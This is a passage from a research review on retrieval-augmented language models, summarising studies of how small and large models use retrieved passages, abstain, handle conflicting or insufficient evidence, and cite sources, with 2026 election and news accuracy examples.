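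### Small models that miss the answer

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested five models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The models first answered without passages, to identify the questions each could answer alone. They then answered with passages from an ordinary search. In a final test, which excluded the 8-billion-parameter model, the first passage always contained the text of the correct answer. Pandey found such a passage for 756 of the questions.

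The table shows the share of questions each model could answer without passages, then its accuracy with passages on the questions it couldn't answer without them and on those it could.

| Parameters | Known alone | Unknown, ordinary search | Unknown, answer in passage | Known, ordinary search | Known, answer in passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million | 1.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion | 9.0% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 36.0% | 43.0% |
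| 3 billion | 13.6% | 6.2% | 12.8% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| 7 billion | 18.5% | 8.0% | 14.6% | 48.8% | 58.4% |

Even with the answer in the passage, the 7-billion-parameter model got only 14.6% of the unknown questions right. When given passages, models also got wrong between 42% and 100% of the questions they had answered correctly alone, although the 100% comes from only 11 questions. With ordinary search, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.815 × 8.0 = 6.5 points on unknown questions and lost 0.185 × 51.2 = 9.5 points on known ones, so it would have done better without searching.

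In most failures, the model's reply had little to do with the passage. When asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, the 3-billion-parameter model called it a large body of water. Telling this model that it could rely on its own knowledge hardly helped. In a smaller trial, it scored 12.5% with that instruction, 12.0% without it, and 19.5% with no passages.

These results have several weaknesses. Pandey counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so "between 1887 and 1889" was wrong for the Eiffel Tower because the reference was "1889". More lenient scoring would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. Exact matching also decided which questions counted as known, so a model could be scored as losing an answer when it only worded it differently after being given a passage. To save memory, Pandey rounded the models' parameters to 4 bits, which can make them less accurate.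 But the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which ran at higher precision, also got worse with search, falling from 24.0% to 17.5%. None of the models was finetuned to read passages, and the study is one person's work on free hardware.

The biggest problem is probably that many passages contain the text of the answer without supporting it. Pandey's datastore held about 2% of English Wikipedia, so the article that answers a given question was usually missing, but 76% of the questions had a passage containing the text of the answer. If the question is where Jutland is, for example, a passage can mention Denmark without saying that Jutland is there. The better of two basic search methods put a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for only 38% of Natural Questions and 31% of HotpotQA. Pandey concedes that some mentions may be incidental, and found the same pattern after dropping the lowest-scoring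 15% of passages, but the share of incidental mentions could be much higher than 15%. If so, many of the 7-billion-parameter model's refusals, which made up 24% of its failures, were the right response.

Jin and colleagues' experiments with the same family of models support this reading. A single search of all of Wikipedia more than doubled the score of their 3-billion-parameter model, without further training, on questions about single facts, also scored by exact match. Small models can evidently use passages that answer the question. Pandey's figures are better evidence that irrelevant passages make small models drop answers they already had.

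### Small models with the right documents

The best evidence for small models comes from public health. In *Healthier LLMs*, Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026) tested models on 7,929 multiple-choice questions about UK government guidance. A language model wrote each question from one section of the guidance, and the tested models could search all 5,358 sections. Without search, GPT-4.5 scored highest, at 92.5%. With search, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 97.9% and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 95.6%. Of the 11 models, only the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored below 92.5% with search, at 66.4%.

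This test suited retrieval unusually well. Every question had its answer in the datastore, and the best search put the right section in its top five 97% of the time. When the models received only one section, it was the right one at most 80% of the time, but nearly all the models still beat GPT-4.5's score. Even when the section was only related, it was often enough to rule out the wrong answer options, or it contained the answer as well. GPT-4.5 had no access to the guidance, so the result does not show that a small model can match a large one when both can search.

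Feldman, Harris and colleagues also asked 760 of the questions without answer options. The medium and large models usually included the key points, but even the best model kept strictly to the relevant section in only 64% of its answers. Its other answers added advice from elsewhere. Some of that advice may have been correct, since the automatic judge compared each answer with only one section.

Search was a weaker substitute for model size in fusion physics. For *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 questions about using lasers and similar devices to compress fuel until it fuses. About half require a calculation or a derivation. Three language models graded the answers out of 100, and an answer with a serious physics error could score at most 40. Two research agents searched the literature for evidence.

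| Model | No search | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 34.7 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 64.5 |

Gemma 4, the smaller model, improved mainly by making fewer serious errors. GPT-5.4's gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Search therefore closed about half of the gap between the two models. But a model still has to apply the equation it finds in a paper, and Gemma 4 with search was still 14 points behind GPT-5.4 without it.

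Radha and colleagues also continued pretraining a 49-billion-parameter model on 17 billion tokens of scientific papers, then finetuned it on about a million questions and answers. It gained 10.7 points, less than Gemma 4 gained from search without any further training. The starting models differed, so the comparison is rough, but it supports the team's advice to try retrieval before paying for specialized training.

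Retrieval can also make a small model's answers worse by some measures. In *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (Kelber, Jobst and colleagues, 2026), two Llama models answered 108 questions that draw on several scientific papers. Judge models rated the answers from 1 to 5 for organization, coverage and relevance. With retrieved passages, the average rating fell from 4.19 to 3.72 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 4.32 to 4.04 for the 8-billion-parameter model. These ratings don't measure truth, and without the passages neither model could give a checkable citation.

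### What explains the different results

The studies differ in whether the search could find the answer and in what the model then had to do with it.

| Study | Was the answer in the datastore? | What the model had to do | Small models with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey | Often not, probably | Write the exact reference answer | Worse than without search |
| Feldman, Harris and colleagues | Yes, in one section | Choose an option | Better than a large model without search |
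| Radha and colleagues | Partly, across many papers | Explain, derive or calculate | Much better, but behind a large model |
| Kelber and colleagues | Partly, across several papers | Write a long answer with citations | Lower ratings, but some citations |

A small model with search can replace a large model without search when the task is to look up a fact in a good collection of documents. It's a much weaker replacement when the model has to work out the answer by reasoning.

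Size also affects how well a model uses the passages it is given. Kelber and colleagues tested the same two Llama models on biomedical questions with short answers such as "yes" and "no". Without passages, the models scored about the same, at 64.4% and 64.8%. With the right abstract, the larger model scored 75.6% and the smaller one 62.4%. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that larger models produce more correct answers from the same passages, even though smaller ones gain more in likelihood.

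Even very large models sometimes make statements that the evidence doesn't support. Stolfo (2024), in *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation*, checked each sentence of a model's answer against the retrieved documents and against similar documents from pretraining data. Larger models generally had more support for their statements. But even for Falcon 180B, the largest, about a quarter of the output in answers that contained a correct fact had no support in either source. Documents the search missed may support some of this output. Still, a correct name or date in an answer doesn't guarantee that the sentences around it are true.

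### Passages that don't settle the question

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguished failures to retrieve enough information from failures to use it. They call a set of passages sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a weekend train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Using this definition, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

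The passages were often insufficient. This was true of 55.4% of the questions in Musique, a test that requires combining two to four facts. In such cases a truthful model should usually abstain, but passages made the models less willing to do so:

| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

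Some of this is the intended effect of retrieval, because the models also got more answers right. (Gemini's 100% is suspiciously high, and may be due more to the prompt than to the model's knowledge.) But when the passages were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that the presence of any related text makes a model more confident. By Lin and colleagues' definition, a model becomes less truthful when poor search results lead it to guess where it would otherwise have abstained.

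Abstaining whenever the passages are insufficient would be the simplest fix, but it would discard many correct answers, since the leading models were right on 35–62% of these questions. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training, sometimes a passage supplied the one missing fact, and sometimes a yes-or-no guess was correct.

The smaller models, such as Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, often gave wrong answers or abstained even when the passages contained enough information to answer correctly. Better search would therefore have helped the larger models more reliably than the smaller ones.

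### When the passage contradicts the model

A passage can also be sufficient and wrong. Joren and colleagues' definition allows for this because a system usually can't check the true answer while it is running. If the passage contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, the model has to choose between them. In experiments that Joren and colleagues cite, Xie and colleagues created such conflicts by replacing a name in a passage with a wrong one, or by having a language model write a passage in support of a false answer.

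Whether a model should follow a retrieved passage or its own knowledge depends on which is more reliable for the question. A model that always follows the passage will repeat its errors, but it gains nothing from searching if it always ignores what it finds. Suppose that, on well-known facts, a model is right 90% of the time and the source 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Only the model will be right on 27% of questions, and only the source on 7%, so when they disagree, the model is nearly four times as likely to be right. If, on obscure facts, the model is right 20% of the time and the source 90%, the source is 36 times as likely to be right when they disagree.

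To choose well between its own knowledge and a source, a model needs some idea of how reliable each is on the question. This is another reason to accept Yona and colleagues' view that models still need to be aware of their uncertainty even when they can search. The choice is easier for recent events, since the model's own knowledge is bound to be out of date. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out in *Inside AI's election news diet* that training ends well before polling day, so anything current about a race has to come from web pages.

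### How a falsehood returns through search

Retrieval can reintroduce a myth that finetuning has taught a model not to repeat. Search systems look for text that resembles the question, so a question that assumes something false will resemble pages that make the same assumption. A page that corrects it may use different words or may not exist. In one small example, GopherCite answered that Red Bull gives you wings and cited the company's slogan as evidence. Imitative falsehoods normally come from the training text, but this one came from the datastore.

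The wording of a question can considerably change which sources AI services cite. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported on 151,872 answers from seven AI services about close races in the 2026 US midterms. When questions repeated opponents' attacks on a candidate, reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%. Local news rose to 31%, and partisan outlets rose to only 8.3%. The shift depended on the question, not the service. Someone who has already heard an accusation is therefore likely to get different sources from someone who asks neutrally, though this does not prove that the answers were less accurate.

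People can also put false material where a search will find it. In October 2026 the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted to inventing survey results. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that AI services had used its numbers in answers about 15 races. Several respected poll aggregators, including the *New York Times*, had also included the numbers, so a system that retrieved only from established outlets could still have repeated them. Campaigns and influence operations now write web pages specifically for chatbots to repeat, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes reporting by the US broadcaster NPR.

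### Products that search

Legal research should be a favorable case for retrieval, since legal publishers maintain large collections of cases and statutes. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) tested AI tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, although some legal publishers had advertised their tools as free of hallucinations. The tools did better than GPT-4 used as a general chatbot, which suggests that retrieval reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. Newer tools may well do better.

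News is harder because the facts change and the sources vary in quality. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union (EBU) study that extended an earlier one by the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major inaccuracies, including outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, largely because of its sourcing.

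The 45% can include true answers that credit the wrong broadcaster, so it is not a rate of false answers. The 20% is more relevant to truthfulness, though it doesn't show how the same assistants would have done without search. The BBC's results had improved since its first study.

In a similar test in 2026, the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error. The two tests used different questions, products and standards, so the increase from the EBU's 20% does not mean that assistants got worse.

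*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report from just before the midterms, describes a test of chatbots' voting information by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In the test's October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have made somebody miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the real ones.

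The nonprofit counted 1,571,181 citations, an average of about ten per answer, so web pages must have played a large part overall. But its announcement doesn't give the search settings for each service, and one chatbot could have searched rarely even though the average was high. Part of the research also used an interface for software developers instead of the public website. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there, and the nonprofit replied that its own comparison had found similar answers in both places. We therefore can't tell whether Claude's errors came from not searching, finding old pages or misreading good ones.

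### Training models to cope with poor passages

One remedy is to finetune the reader on a mixture of useful and useless passages. Kelber and colleagues tested a similar approach under harsh conditions. They finetuned Llama models to answer scientific questions from retrieved papers, then had them answer the biomedical questions by searching a collection mainly about computer science and physics.

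| Model | No passages | Passages from the wrong fields | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 64.4% | 49.1% | −15.3 points |
| Llama, 8 billion | 64.8% | 45.9% | −18.9 points |
| Llama, 3 billion, finetuned | 60.6% | 58.0% | −2.6 points |

Finetuning removed most of the damage from irrelevant passages. Without finetuning, the larger model was no better than the smaller one at ignoring them, so finetuning seems to improve this skill more readily than scaling does. But the finetuned model was slightly less accurate without search, and with search it was still less accurate than the model before finetuning was without it. It also made no better use of the right abstract (62.8%, compared with 62.4% before finetuning). Finetuning may have partly taught it to pay less attention to passages in general.

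Training a model to abstain when passages are insufficient has mixed results. Joren and colleagues finetuned a Mistral model on examples with "I don't know" as the answer. The finetuned model often got more answers right, but still gave wrong answers more often than it abstained. Other versions abstained more but got fewer answers right. Wei and colleagues' three-way reward worked better for a model with retrieval, cutting Llama 3.1's wrong answers by about two thirds while raising its accuracy.

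A developer can also leave the model unchanged and decide afterwards which answers to show. Joren and colleagues predicted which answers were wrong from the model's stated confidence and a label for whether the passages were sufficient. This raised accuracy on the answers shown, compared with using confidence alone, by up to 10% for Gemma 2 and by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at some settings. It made no difference for Gemma 2 on Musique, where the model got only 18.4% right and there were few correct answers to select. The method also can't detect a clear but false passage, since that counts as sufficient.

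### Choosing and checking sources

Ranking relevant passages first has well-established benefits. In the public-health study, accuracy generally fell as the right section moved down the list, and free-form answers strayed further from the guidance. But a relevant passage can still be unreliable, and there is much less evidence on ranking sources by trustworthiness. The contrast between WebGPT, whose contractors rated sources for trustworthiness, and GopherCite is only suggestive, because the two systems differed in many other ways.

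Developers can instead restrict the search to a maintained collection. The public-health results show that this can work well when the collection covers the questions, and the biomedical results show the effect of gaps in coverage. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) describes Anthropic's plan to take polling places and similar details for the midterms from a database run by Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit. The plan dates from mid-October, and the nonprofit's October figures do not separate answers from before and after the change, so its effect is unknown.

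Checking citations catches a different error, in which the source is sound but doesn't support the answer. Software can do much of this checking. In Stolfo's study, people agreed with an automatic checker's verdicts 82% of the time, and 98% of the time when it found no support for a sentence in a partly correct answer. Small models make many citation errors. Kelber and colleagues scored citations on a measure that combines the share of citations given that were correct with the share of all correct citations that were given. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 17.7% before finetuning, and its finetuned versions reached about 24%.

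Automatic judges are less dependable on finer points. Feldman, Harris and colleagues had two experts and a judge model assess whether answers accurately reflected the meaning of the guidance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two experts' agreement with each other was 0.46, while the judge's agreement was 0.06 with one expert and 0.17 with the other.

A citation check would not have caught the problem with the Wedgewood polls, because an answer could quote them accurately and link to the right page. The problem came to light only when FiftyPlusOne, a poll aggregator, examined the firm's raw data and asked questions. After the firm confessed, another aggregator, Decision Desk HQ, removed 17 of the firm's polls from its averages. A chatbot that consults those averages can then give better answers without retraining.
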